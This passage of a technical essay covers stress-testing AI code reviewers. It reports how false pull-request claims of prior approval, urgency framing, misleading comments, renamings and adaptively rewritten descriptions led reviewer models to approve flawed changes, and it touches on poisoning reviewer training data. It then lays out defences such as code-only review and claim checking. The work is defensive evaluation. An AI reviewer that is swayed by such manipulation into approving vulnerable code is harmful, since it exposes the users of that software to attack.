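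None of this explains why a reviewer misses the invoice flaw. The three functions have no loops, and anyone who reads them in order can see that the query ignores the customer. Somebody has also already found and explained the flaws in these benchmarks. The theorem applies equally to every model, so it can't explain why GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, or why GPT-5.5 rose from 27% to 75% when it received the right code.

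Unwritten rules are a separate difficulty. The theorem is about questions that have a definite answer, but one that no single method can always compute. Whether an accountant may open her clients' invoices is up to the shop, and if the shop hasn't written its decision down, no analysis of the code can recover it.

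## Testing whether irrelevant edits and author claims change the verdict

If the developer renames `load_invoice` or moves the database query from its own file into the helper, customers can still download each other's invoices, so a reviewer that found the flaw before the edit should also find it afterwards. The pull request's description shouldn't change the verdict either, because it doesn't affect which invoices the code sends or who receives them.

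Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, require that a detector's correct prediction stay the same when an edit leaves a flaw in place and change when an edit adds or repairs one. To check that predictions change when they should, a tester needs the fixed versions of the code here too.

Descriptions need a slightly looser rule, because a true claim may help the reviewer reach the right verdict. For example, the developer might write that a shared filter protects the page, and the filter does exist and cover it. A false claim should not change the verdict.

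### Separating the effect of an edit from chance

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, as Chen and colleagues found when they reran PRGuard. So if an AI reviewer finds a flaw and then misses it after a renaming, the renaming may not have caused the miss.

To test whether an edit changes the verdict, a tester can take the flaws the reviewer found on its first run and have it review each one twice more, once with the code unchanged and once with the edit. The model, settings, instructions and grading have to stay the same. Suppose the reviewer found 200 flaws at first. If it then misses 12 (6%) in the unchanged code and 30 (15%) in the edited code, 9 percentage points of the loss are due to the edit. Without the unchanged reruns, the tester would have attributed all 15 points to the edit.

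Some losses in the reruns are expected, because the reviewer will have found a few of the 200 flaws by luck. Liu and Gao (2026) encountered this problem in *Trusting the Tool*, a study of how models use notes from code-analysis tools. They grouped functions by a model's first verdict and counted how many verdicts later flipped. Prompt changes that added no information produced about as many flips as the changes they meant to study, so they stopped attributing the flips to the studied changes.

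Starting only from flaws that the reviewer found has another drawback, which is that it can't show any gains. Suppose the reviewer had also missed 50 flaws on its first run, and the tester ran those again too:

| | Of the 200 found at first | Of the 50 missed at first | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code, run again | 188 | 10 | 198 |
| Edited code | 170 | 28 | 198 |

Here the edit changes which flaws the reviewer finds but not its recall. That may be tolerable when the flaws are honest mistakes, but it would be a serious weakness against an author who can submit several versions until one passes.

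The tester should also check the edit, because a seemingly harmless rewrite can remove the flaw or break the page. This means running the project's tests on the edited code and confirming that the proof of concept still works.

### McNemar's test

The 9-point difference could itself be luck. McNemar's test estimates how likely that is, and it takes advantage of the fact that the same flaws went through both runs. Suppose five of the 200 flaws were lost both times:

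| | Edited version: found | Edited version: missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun: found | 163 | 25 |
| Unchanged rerun: missed | 7 | 5 |

The 163 flaws found both times and the five missed both times reveal nothing about the difference between the runs. That leaves 32 flaws with different results. If the edit had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the chance of getting a split at least as uneven as 7 to 25, in either direction, from 32 fair tosses:

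```
p = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + ... + C(32,7)] / 2^32 ≈ 0.002
```

C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 32 flaws. Chance alone would produce a split like this about twice in a thousand tests, so the edit very probably did some harm. The 95% interval for the size of the effect is wide, roughly 4 to 14 points.

The test has little power when only a few results change. Five losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.06, while six losses and no gains bring it below the usual threshold of 0.05. A company testing with a dozen private flaws would therefore get below the threshold only if the reviewer stopped catching at least half of them. With so few flaws, a p-value above the threshold doesn't show that the reviewer is robust.

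Running each case several times gives steadier results, but ten runs on one flaw provide evidence about only that flaw. The tester should therefore calculate how often the reviewer finds each flaw in each version, then compare those rates. Testing many edits makes false positives more likely. Even if none of 15 harmless edits has any effect, testing each separately gives about an even chance that at least one will appear statistically significant.

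### Edits that leave the flaw in place

When Risse and Böhme applied 11 kinds of behaviour-preserving edit to the test code, the scores of six detectors fell. Training the detectors on edited code recovered about two thirds of the loss, but only if the test used the same kind of edit. When the test used a different kind, scores fell further. A vendor could therefore make its reviewer look robust by training it on commonly tested edits, so a buyer should also test with some kinds of its own.

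These were small classifiers of single functions, as were the two detectors tested in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025). Their predictions changed in 49% of cases after edits that preserved what the code does. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that rewriting code could also lower detection by larger models. In some cases it raised detection, perhaps because the rewrites removed misleading cues. Coding agents found more flaws than plain language models did, but rewriting affected them too.

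An AI reviewer that scores well on ordinary code may still change its verdict after irrelevant edits. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools that includes its own experiments, found little correlation between scores on ordinary code and stability under edits. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that detectors with high recall on unedited code can still have poor robustness to edits.

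The newest evidence on agents comes from *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. This is harder than code review in one respect, because a reviewer can explain a flaw without being able to trigger it.

Zhu and colleagues first noticed the effect in ordinary project histories. Two neighbouring commits in Mongoose, a networking library, behaved identically and contained the same flaw, but the later one had moved some of the code into a helper in another file. The agent found the flaw in the earlier commit, but in the later one it followed a false lead until its budget ran out. Because a single case could be chance, the researchers collected 21 common kinds of edit from real commits and had a language model apply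 them to other programs. They checked the edited programs with the projects' own tests and a proof of concept.

Across six combinations of model and harness, the mean success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, had the highest success rate on the original code, and the team also tried simpler edits on it:

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
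| Reformatted | 66.7% |
| `if`–`else` chains replaced by `switch` | 65.0% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Variables and functions renamed | 23.3% |
| The 21 edits from real projects, on average | 36.8% |

Reformatting made little difference, but renaming did great damage. However, the new names could be confusing, which would trouble a human reader too. To learn how a reviewer copes with everyday changes, a tester should use names that a colleague might plausibly choose.

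Repeated runs make it unlikely that chance explains the drop. With one to nine runs per task, GPT-5.6 Sol's success on the original code stayed between 62% and 65%, and the gap between the original and six of the more damaging edits stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points. Quadrupling the agent's budget still left a gap of 19.8 points.

The team's task selection also shows why a fresh run on the original code matters. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved every task in a screening run with different limits, but it solved only 63.3% on the original code in the main test. Using the screening run as the baseline would have made the edits appear to lower the solve rate by 63 points instead of about 26.

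Selection may also explain part of the 26 points. Screening favours tasks whose published code happens to suit the model, so almost any rewrite could make them harder. Consistent with this, success fell each time the researchers applied one of four edits in reverse, for example by moving code out of helpers instead of into them, though they tried this on only four tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been trained on some of the published code, which would be harder to recognise after a rewrite. The sample seems small too, since the published rates mostly move in steps of about 1.7 or 3.3 points, which suggests a few dozen runs for each version. The results show that ordinary edits can stop a current agent from finding a flaw, but a team's own reviewer may not show the same drop in success.

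### False comments in the code

Comments don't affect what a program does, so an author can put a false one next to any line. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one flaw, and varied only the comments. Some comments were accurate, and others falsely claimed that somebody had already reviewed the code or that another system dealt with the danger. In 9,366 trials with eight models, he found no statistically significant effect. Five of the models show the range of results:

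| Model | Found without comments | Found with false comments | Flaws lost | Flaws gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

Llama's recall barely changed, but its result changed on 23 of the 100 programs. Thornton ran each case once, partly on the grounds that frontier models at this setting answer almost the same way every time. If that also held for Llama, the comments must have caused the 23 changes, helping about as often as they hurt. Otherwise, the changes may be ordinary variation. Rerunning the programs without comments would have shown which explanation was right.

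The result is good evidence against a large effect on code like this, but weaker evidence against a modest one. Thornton considers a 5-point loss enough to matter in practice, but on 100 programs, five losses and no gains would not have been statistically significant.

The programs were also easy to review, since they were typically 15 to 60 lines long and rule-based scanners could detect every flaw. An answer counted as correct if it contained a keyword for the flaw, which a model could sometimes pick up from the false comment. An audit of 14 answers found one where this had happened. Because every program was vulnerable, the test can't show whether the comments affected false alarms.

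Thornton also tried three more elaborate kinds of comment on the first 30 of the 100 programs and found no measurable loss of detection compared with the same 30 without the comments. Detection with the comments was 2 to 11 points higher than in the results for all 100 programs, but most of that difference came from the selection of programs. The first 30 were easier to begin with and included none in Java, the hardest language for the models. Comparing each program only with itself avoids this selection effect.

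### Claims in the pull request

A description can sway a reviewer more than a comment can, because it gives a reason for the whole change. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tests whether false reasons get flawed changes approved. The researchers reversed 150 security fixes and presented each reversed fix under 15 framings. The reviewers, built on eight different models, could search the repository and had to approve or reject each change. Their instructions didn't mention security.

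The framings differ in what a reviewer would need in order to check them:

| Where the claim can be checked | Example of a claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the diff | The change only tidies the code, or comes with tests | Reviewers often noticed the contradiction |
| In the rest of the repository | The check being removed was redundant | Mixed, with some reviewers repeating the claim without looking for another check |
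| Outside the repository | Somebody approved the change earlier, or another product requires it | Among the most effective, with weaker reviewers rejecting fewer than 35% of changes in some cases |

Reviewers built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the changes under every framing. The other five reviewers rejected far fewer under the most effective framings. The remaining framings used pressure or distraction instead of giving a reason, and their effect varied widely by model. When the description appealed to urgency, Grok Code Fast rejected 10% of the changes and DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%.

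How easily a reviewer can check a claim explains much, but not all, of the pattern. Whether a change fixes a bug depends on the code in the repository, yet false claims of a fix worked about as well on weaker reviewers as claims about outside facts. Claiming that the change improved security was among the least effective framings, perhaps because the diff often showed a protection being removed. A contradiction in the diff helps only if the reviewer looks for it, and Grok Code Fast rejected only 15% of changes whose descriptions listed many edits that weren't in the diff.

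A rejection also doesn't show that the reviewer recognized the security risk. For use-after-free flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a security reason for rejecting only 30% of the changes, and GPT-5.5 only 20%. Reviewers often described the memory error correctly without explaining why it was dangerous.

### Why claims that nobody can check matter most

The reviewer can check the developer's claim that a shared filter protects the invoice page by looking for the filter in the code. But it can't use the repository to check a claim that the head of security approved the page last week, so it has to believe the claim, disregard it, or ask somebody.

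The reviewer is usually right to disregard a claim that the change has been approved, because approval doesn't add the missing ownership check. A claim that the shop has decided to let all customers see each other's invoices is harder to judge. If it is true, the code is correct, but the shop may never have recorded the decision anywhere the reviewer can read. Only someone who doesn't depend on the author's word can confirm it. An AI reviewer that approves the change because of such a claim lets the author make the decision.

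Liu and Gao showed that claims can do harm even when a reviewer could check them. They gave models a C or C++ function and notes in the style of an analysis tool, and compared true notes with false ones about the same operations. Some of the false notes could be refuted just by reading the function, because they claimed that a missing check was present and cited a line for it.

One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of 83 flaws with the true notes and 64% with the false assurances. With the false assurances, it missed ten flaws it had found with the true notes and found one it had missed (p = 0.012). When the notes instead wrongly claimed that a check was missing from repaired functions, the model cleared 79% of them, up from 67% with true notes, apparently because it looked for the check and found it.

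Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by 16 points more than false alarms did. The effect varied in size, and two of the four models tested earlier were not misled at all because they flagged most functions whatever the notes claimed. A plausible explanation for the larger effect of assurances is that an alarm gives the model something to look for, while an assurance leads it to stop looking. A tester who tries only false alarms could therefore conclude that a reviewer checks the claims it is given, even if it accepts false assurances without checking them.

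### How SEVRA-Bench chose its cases

Melo and colleagues ran two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, on the full set of 2,250 pull requests and kept only the 1,062 that at least one of them approved. Both models are also among the eight reviewers in the results. Since the test includes only pull requests that one or both of them wrongly approved, their scores are lower than they would have been on the full set and can't be compared fairly with the other six models' scores.

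The filter also affects the comparison between framings. The two models usually caught the cases that presented the change as tidying up, so the filter removed many of these and left the hardest ones. It removed far fewer of the cases that claimed earlier approval, so the differences between framings may have been larger before filtering. The framings also no longer cover exactly the same code changes, so part of any difference between them may come from the code.

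Every pull request in SEVRA-Bench contains a flaw, and Melo and colleagues report no benign controls, so a reviewer that rejected everything would score 100%. They also report no results for the same changes with plain, honest descriptions. The benchmark can therefore show that one false description misleads reviewers more often than another, but not how many flaws a reviewer would have caught with an honest description.

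Each reviewer assessed each pull request once. When GLM-5 approved a change because of a claim about earlier approval, it rejected the same code under other framings more than 80% of the time. But the researchers selected cases where GLM-5 had made a mistake, and some of those mistakes would probably have disappeared in a rerun. The large gaps between strong and weak reviewers are more reliable than the measured effect of any one framing.

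### Ordinary context and the reviewer's own instructions

Text can affect a verdict without making any claim about the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same functions and varied who had supposedly written them, how the instructions described the task, and what an earlier check had supposedly concluded. Each comparison set an alarming version against a reassuring one. The figures below are the changes in recall and in the false positive rate, in percentage points, on 435 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions:

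| Model | Author is a newcomer, not a security expert | Instructions warn about missed flaws, not false alarms | Earlier check found the code vulnerable, not safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |

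Across all the C and C++ comparisons, each extra point of recall came with about one extra point of false positives. Alarming context thus made most models more likely to flag code, but no better at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones. Without the repaired versions in the test, the higher recall would have looked like an improvement.

GPT-5.2 sometimes did the opposite, flagging less code after reading that an earlier check had found the code vulnerable. So a team can't assume that a warning will make its AI reviewer flag more code.

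Most of these differences are larger than chance would explain. Across C and C++, Java and Python, 133 of 144 recall differences were significant under McNemar's test. When Shahriar and colleagues repeated the tests three times on a smaller set with seven of the models, 37 of 42 differences remained distinguishable from zero. Changing the author's reputation flipped Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict on 27 vulnerable functions, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. The researchers' interpretation that two real effects cancel out is less convincing, because ordinary variation between runs would produce much the same pattern.

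The instructions, which the defender writes, had the largest average effect. When they stressed that clearing safe code quickly prevents delays, recall fell about 25 points below its level with neutral instructions. Instructions that warned about the damage from a missed flaw hardly changed recall. Instructions like Airbnb's, which discouraged doubtful findings, may therefore lower recall more than intended. A team can measure this with the same paired test, by running its cases with its current instructions and with a neutral version.

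### Why the studies disagree

Thornton found no significant effect of false comments, while the other studies found large effects of other text. Newer or better models can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 was in both Thornton's test and Shahriar and colleagues' test. It had a net loss of one flaw in 100 in the first, but in the second, the author's reputation alone moved its recall on C and C++ code by 18 to 46 points.

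The studies differ in several other ways:

| | Thornton | Melo and colleagues | Shahriar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Short programs with one flaw | Reversed fixes in whole repositories | Single functions |
| Question | Which vulnerabilities are there? | Approve or reject? | Safe or vulnerable? |
| Cases | All 100 that he wrote | Those that at least one of two weaker models approved | Existing datasets, without such a filter |
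| Main comparison | False comments and no comments | One false story and another | Alarming and reassuring context |
| Safe code | None | None | For C and C++ only |

How much irrelevant edits and author claims change the verdict probably depends heavily on the difficulty of the code. In Shahriar and colleagues' test, changing the author's reputation changed recall by 17 points on average for flaws that required reasoning about the program's state or conditions, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Thornton's programs mostly contained flaws that models recognise easily. Other text can influence the verdict more when the code doesn't settle the answer, as is often the case with single functions and diffs.

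Shahriar and colleagues measure the gap between a reassuring prompt and an alarming one, so their gaps are often larger than the effect of adding one piece of text to a neutral prompt. For example, when the supposed author was a security expert, recall for Llama and three other open models was 7 to 17 points lower than with a neutral prompt.

Thornton also asked models directly to find vulnerabilities, whereas the SEVRA-Bench reviewers were not reminded to look for them. The wording of the prompt affected his results too. When he added false comments, models stopped detecting 14 flaws with the standard prompt, compared with four when the prompt told them not to trust comments. He did not rerun the tests, so some of the losses in both counts may be due to chance.

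Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, for instance by pairing the same false claim with an obvious flaw and then a complex one, so a team can't predict from these studies how far a false description will sway its own reviewer. To measure this, the team can run the reviewer on each flawed piece of code twice with a plain description and once with a false claim, then do the same with the fixed versions. It should group the claims by whether the reviewer can check them in the diff, in the repository or not at all. If the false claim lowers recall and the false alarm rate by the same amount, the reviewer has become more lenient with all code. If it lowers only recall, the reviewer is accepting the claim where the code contradicts it.

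## Limiting what the change's author can tell the reviewer

The cheapest defence against a misleading description is to tell the reviewer, in its instructions, to ignore what the author says. Shahriar and colleagues tried two such instructions on flawed code with misleading pull-request text. One told the model in general terms to ignore the text. The other named each kind of text and warned that the code's author might have written it. The table gives the share of flaws that a model found without the text but missed with it:

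| Model | No instruction | General instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% |

The specific instruction helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini a great deal, but Claude missed more flaws with it than without it.

Liu and Gao found that a promising instruction can also fail on new cases. They reworded a tool's false assurances as claims to verify, which raised the share of flaws found from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to compare wordings. On new functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A team that tries several wordings and keeps the best one should retest it on new cases.

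Vendors can also train a model to resist manipulation, but this training can make it reject harmless text. In some tests in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), trained models refused harmless tasks up to 90% of the time when the task came late in the prompt, compared with less than 10% before training. The tests didn't involve code review, but they are a good reason to test every defence on honest changes too.

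### Reviewing the code without the author's text

In a code-only review, the AI reviewer gets the diff and the repository, but not the title, the description, the commit messages or any comments that the pull request adds or edits, so none of these can sway it. If the developer of the invoice page has written that a shared filter checks ownership, the reviewer doesn't see this and has to find the filter itself or report that the check is missing.

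Hiding the description isn't enough if the reviewer can fetch it from GitHub or read the repository's commit messages. To check whether the reviewer still sees this text, a team can put an unusual, harmless word in each of these places and search the reviewer's logs for it. The harness should remove comments only from a copy of the code, because some comments control compilers and other tools, and should leave blank lines in their place so that the line numbers still match.

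Names can also mislead. A function called `load_owned_invoice` sounds as if it checks ownership, even if it doesn't. But replacing every name would probably do more harm than good, because renaming badly hurt the agent's performance in Zhu and colleagues' test.

The main drawback of a code-only review is that it leaves out the description, which may be the only place where the author states what the code is for. A reviewer who reads "Customers can download their own invoices" knows which rule the new page breaks. Comments can also be useful, so it makes sense to keep those that predate the change.

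Thornton tested comment removal and three other defences with four commercial models, on the short flawed programs whose false comments had shown no significant effect:

| Defence | Flaws found | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | – |
| Remove all comments | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |
| Review with and without comments, keep all findings | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Give the reviewer a rule-based scanner's findings to verify | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |
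| Warn the reviewer about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |

The first row, with no defence, isn't comparable with the others. The detection rate is higher with warnings than with no defence, even though the warnings recovered none of the earlier misses. Judging by the percentages, each model had about 290 trials with each defence and about 100 without, and the extra trials probably include the easiest programs several times. The first row also implies about 30 misses, not 57.

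Thornton advises against removing comments because DeepSeek Chat found 93% of the flaws with the false comments and 89% after their removal. This is weak evidence that removing comments hurts detection, because DeepSeek also found 89% in the versions written without comments, and its gain from the false comments was small enough to be chance. Even accurate comments that warned of the flaw raised detection by no more than three points for any of the five commercial models in the main test. Comments had little effect in these programs but may matter more in a large codebase, where they can explain who calls a function or what a value means.

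The scanner's findings helped most, but Thornton had confirmed beforehand that scanners could detect every flaw in the set. Scanner findings would be much less useful for the invoice page's missing ownership check, since the scanners Duarte and colleagues tested found no access-control flaws. Thornton's set also contained no safe programs, so Thornton could not measure how often the defences raised false alarms.

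### Comparing it with a review that includes the text

The team then runs a second review with the description and comments included, and compares the findings. For the invoice page, there are four possible outcomes:

| Code-only review | Review with the text | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the missing check | Reports it | Handle it like any other finding |
| Reports the missing check | Doesn't report it | Keep the finding and check what the author claimed |
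| Doesn't report it | Reports the missing check | Keep the finding, since the description may have supplied the rule |
| Doesn't report it | Doesn't report it | Not treat the agreement as proof that the page is safe |

The review that includes the author's text should be able to add findings, but not dismiss one just because the author offers a reassuring explanation. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI* that instructions to distrust comments gave most detectors little protection. A separate code-only review helped where later steps couldn't overturn it, and filtering out comments that couldn't be confirmed from the visible code helped most.

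The two reviews may disagree by chance rather than because of the text, so a team should run the code-only review twice during testing to see how often its findings change.

Two reviews cost about twice as much as one, and keeping the findings from both adds false alarms. If each review wrongly flags 5% of safe changes, together they wrongly flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. The team should include safe changes with true explanations in its test, such as an invoice page that a shared filter protects. If the reviews still report a missing check in these changes, the defence has made the reviewer ignore useful information.

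### Checking the author's claims one by one

Chen and colleagues treat everything the author writes as a claim to verify against the implementation and the surrounding repository. A team can have a model list the claims in a pull request, then check each one separately. For the invoice page, the list might look like this:

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| A shared filter checks ownership | The filter's code, and a refused request for another customer's invoice | A comment that mentions the filter |
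| The tests cover access | A test that requests another customer's invoice | A passing test that requests only the customer's own |
| The head of security approved the page | An approval of this version, in a record the author can't edit | A ticket number in the description |
| Customers may see each other's invoices | A decision by whoever is responsible for the rule | The author's word |

Even a genuine approval confirms only that somebody approved the page, so it shouldn't cancel a finding. If the checker can't confirm a claim, it should mark the claim as unconfirmed and leave the finding open. This matters most for claims that can't be checked against the repository, such as the made-up expert assessments in some of Melo and colleagues' pull requests.

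The best evidence for separate checking comes from Liu and Gao. In their test, one call to the model checked each note from a code-analysis tool against the function, and the reviewing model then saw which notes the code contradicted. On functions they had not used before, checking raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found despite false assurances from 54% to 66% (23 flaws gained, 6 lost, p = 0.002). For qwen-plus, the share rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. When the notes were true, checking didn't reduce deepseek-chat's accuracy. The share of flaws qwen-plus found fell by 5 percentage points, which could also be chance.

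Showing the reviewer the contradicted notes gained 13 points during development, compared with 6 for leaving them out without telling the reviewer. Deleting every assurance without checking it was worse than either, because it gave no protection against false assurances and lowered recall by 10 points when the assurances were true.

When asked directly, the checker, deepseek-chat, refuted 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones, but it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. A team should therefore use the checker to test reassuring claims, and not let it dismiss concerns that the author or a tool has raised.

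Each of these notes described a single function, so the model could refute the false notes by reading the code in front of it. An author's claim about a filter in another file is harder to check. The model that makes the list may also miss an implicit claim, such as a title that calls a change a minor cleanup. A team should test the checker with true, false and uncheckable claims, and count how often it confirms the true ones, refutes the false ones and leaves the rest open.

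### Using the old rules and limiting permissions

The reviewer should take its instructions from the repository as it stood before the change. Otherwise the author can edit the rules for their own review, which is possible with Copilot now that it reads instruction files from the author's branch. The drawback is that a team can't try out new rules in the pull request that proposes them. A team can find out which version a product uses by adding a harmless formatting rule to the instruction file in a test pull request. If the review follows the rule, the product is reading the author's version.

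The older repository is a safer source, but it can be wrong. Its documentation may be out of date, and the change's author may have written some of it. An old comment that a filter covers all invoice pages, for example, still needs checking.

The reviewer also shouldn't hold passwords, access keys or the power to merge. This limits the damage if the author's text influences its verdict, though it doesn't make the verdict more accurate. A reviewer that can only read the code and post comments can't deploy the invoice page or change the shop's database. GitHub has a setting that counts Copilot's approval towards the required number, and the team should leave it off.

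These limits make some checks harder. For instance, a reviewer without access to the shop's internal records can't look up an approval. A separate program can look it up and return only the result, so the reviewer never holds the key to those records. Tests that need passwords can run elsewhere with dummy accounts. Merging also takes longer because it has to wait for a person or another control.

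A team can test the permissions in a copy of the repository that contains a fake password. A tester uses the reviewer's account to try to read the password, change a protected branch, approve a pull request and merge it. Every attempt should fail. The team should repeat this test whenever it changes the harness or adds a tool.

### Why passing a fixed test isn't enough

Thornton used the same comments throughout and did not test an author who revises them in response to the reviewer. This gap is important because Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that fixed persuasive wording largely failed, while adapted descriptions got flawed changes approved in 32 of 33 cases. Removing the descriptions, commit messages and comments led to rejection in 28 of those 32 cases.

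A reviewer that resists every description in a test may still approve a flaw when the change's author rewrites the description. A larger fixed test doesn't solve this, because the author needs only one version that works. If each new version independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. An author who learns from each attempt could do better.

The team should keep some test descriptions private, replace them regularly, and ask testers who know about the defences to look for weaknesses. It should also carry findings over from one version of a pull request to the next. If the reviewer reported a missing ownership check yesterday and only the description has changed since, the finding should stay open.

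Even with the text removed, the author still controls the code. In *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026), the share of attacks that reviewers detected was 10 to 18 percentage points lower when the harmful changes came with genuine work and a description that covered both. The researchers didn't measure the effects of the extra code and the description separately, so it is unclear how much removing the text would improve detection. Asking change authors to submit unrelated work separately would at least give the reviewer less to sort through.

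Someone could also tamper with the data used to train the reviewer. Thornton cites research in which this led models to write vulnerable code, and it could in principle also teach a reviewer to overlook certain flaws. A team should record the model's supplier, its version and any data since used to adapt it. If the team runs the model itself, it should check that the files match those the developer published. Liu and Gao point out that the model behind an undated name can change, so the team should use a dated version where the vendor offers one. After every update, it should rerun its full set of flawed and fixed changes and include some new private cases. These steps can reveal a substituted model or a general loss of accuracy, but they may miss a weakness that appears only with particular code or wording, which is one more reason not to give the reviewer the power to merge.

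## Confirming findings before people act on them

An AI reviewer's findings can be wrong, so somebody has to check them before a developer rewrites code because of them. For example, the reviewer might report that the invoice page lets customers read each other's invoices when a shared filter already prevents this. The developer could then waste an afternoon duplicating the filter's check.

### From a reported finding to a confirmed flaw

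The first step is to remove duplicates. Three agents might report the missing ownership check in the route, in `load_invoice` and in the database query. These reports describe one flaw if a single repair would resolve all three. Even simple AI tools identify duplicates well when they can compare the affected lines, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), an account by the security firm Trail of Bits of its work with OpenAI on open-source projects. Some duplicates still get through. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November because many flaws it had reported to open-source projects duplicated its other reports, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Merging reports of different flaws is worse than missing a duplicate, because a developer who repairs one flaw may then close the report of the other.

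The next step is to check each premise against the code. For the invoice finding, the premises are that a customer can reach the route and choose the invoice number, that nothing checks who owns the invoice, and that the shop means invoices to be private. The finding is wrong if the code contradicts any of these, and it stays open if nobody can confirm one. Project documents help with this check. Trail of Bits found that a cryptography project's security documentation sharply reduced false positives, and that models rated everything critical without guidance on severity.

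Then someone, often the agent itself, builds a proof of concept and runs it in an isolated copy of the application. For the invoice page, the proof of concept sends the same request as the test cases, for another customer's invoice. The request should go through the web address, because a script that calls `load_invoice` directly would bypass any filter that runs before the route. The output should contain the other customer's invoice, since an empty page could also return a success code.

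After the repair, the team reruns the proof of concept and checks that legitimate users, including accounts staff, can still open invoices. It should also rerun the proof of concept from every report it merged as a duplicate. If one still works, that report described a different flaw.

A failed proof of concept doesn't prove the code is safe, because the test may have used the wrong settings or missed a necessary step. Chen and colleagues left two flaws out of their benchmark because they had no working proof of concept, but a team deciding what to repair should keep such findings open.

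### What running the code can settle

Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm by running the program, because a sanitizer reports the illegal access when it happens and nobody has to decide whether the access was allowed. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla rates most such errors in Firefox as high severity based on the sanitizer's report, without building a working attack. This avoids dismissing a flaw just because nobody has yet worked out how to exploit it.

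Someone still has to check the test's conditions. Firefox confines web pages to restricted processes. When Mozilla's AI system tests for escapes from these processes, Mozilla lets it modify Firefox's source code, provided the modified code runs only inside the restricted process. The test remains valid because it assumes an attacker has already taken over that process. Making the same modification in the privileged process would invalidate the result.

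Running a test is less conclusive when the reported flaw involves a business rule. The invoice test shows that one customer can download another's invoice, but not that the shop forbids it. Where the rule is obvious, a demonstration is convincing. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, someone who wasn't logged in could change the delivery address on another customer's order, and the vendor confirmed the flaw. When the rule is less obvious, the person responsible for it has to say what it is.

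Races are hard to confirm because the proof of concept can fail even when the flaw is real. If two requests collide in the dangerous order once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of missing the flaw, and about 3,000 attempts reduce that chance to 5%. A tester can improve the odds by lengthening the period in which the requests can collide. For the shop's gift vouchers, this could mean adding a pause to the test copy between reading the balance and subtracting from it. Mozilla's system did something similar without changing the code, by making Firefox copy a very long list while another operation interfered. Some races are easy to demonstrate, such as the one Chen and colleagues showed in a spending limit on a lab installation.

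### How PRGuard checks its own findings

PRGuard, the reviewer that Chen and colleagues built in August 2026, automatically checks the premises without running the repository's code. It collects evidence before it proposes a flaw because the researchers were concerned that if a model goes straight from a diff to a verdict, its first guess will determine what evidence it looks for.

PRGuard first uses fixed programs to gather the code that calls the changed functions, the definitions they use, and similar pages that apply a security check. A model then describes what the change does and marks anything it can't establish from the code as unknown. PRGuard also compares the change with 21 known ways that code goes wrong, which the researchers derived from 14 development cases. It may search more code after a match, but it doesn't count the match as evidence of a flaw.

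Only then does the model state a candidate flaw, such as "a logged-in customer can request any invoice because the lookup ignores the owner". The candidate includes what an attacker would need to do and what evidence is missing. A separate call to the model tests the premises of that candidate and can't replace it with a new one. It can request a few missing definitions before it chooses an outcome:

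| Outcome | For the invoice page | What PRGuard does |
|---|---|---|
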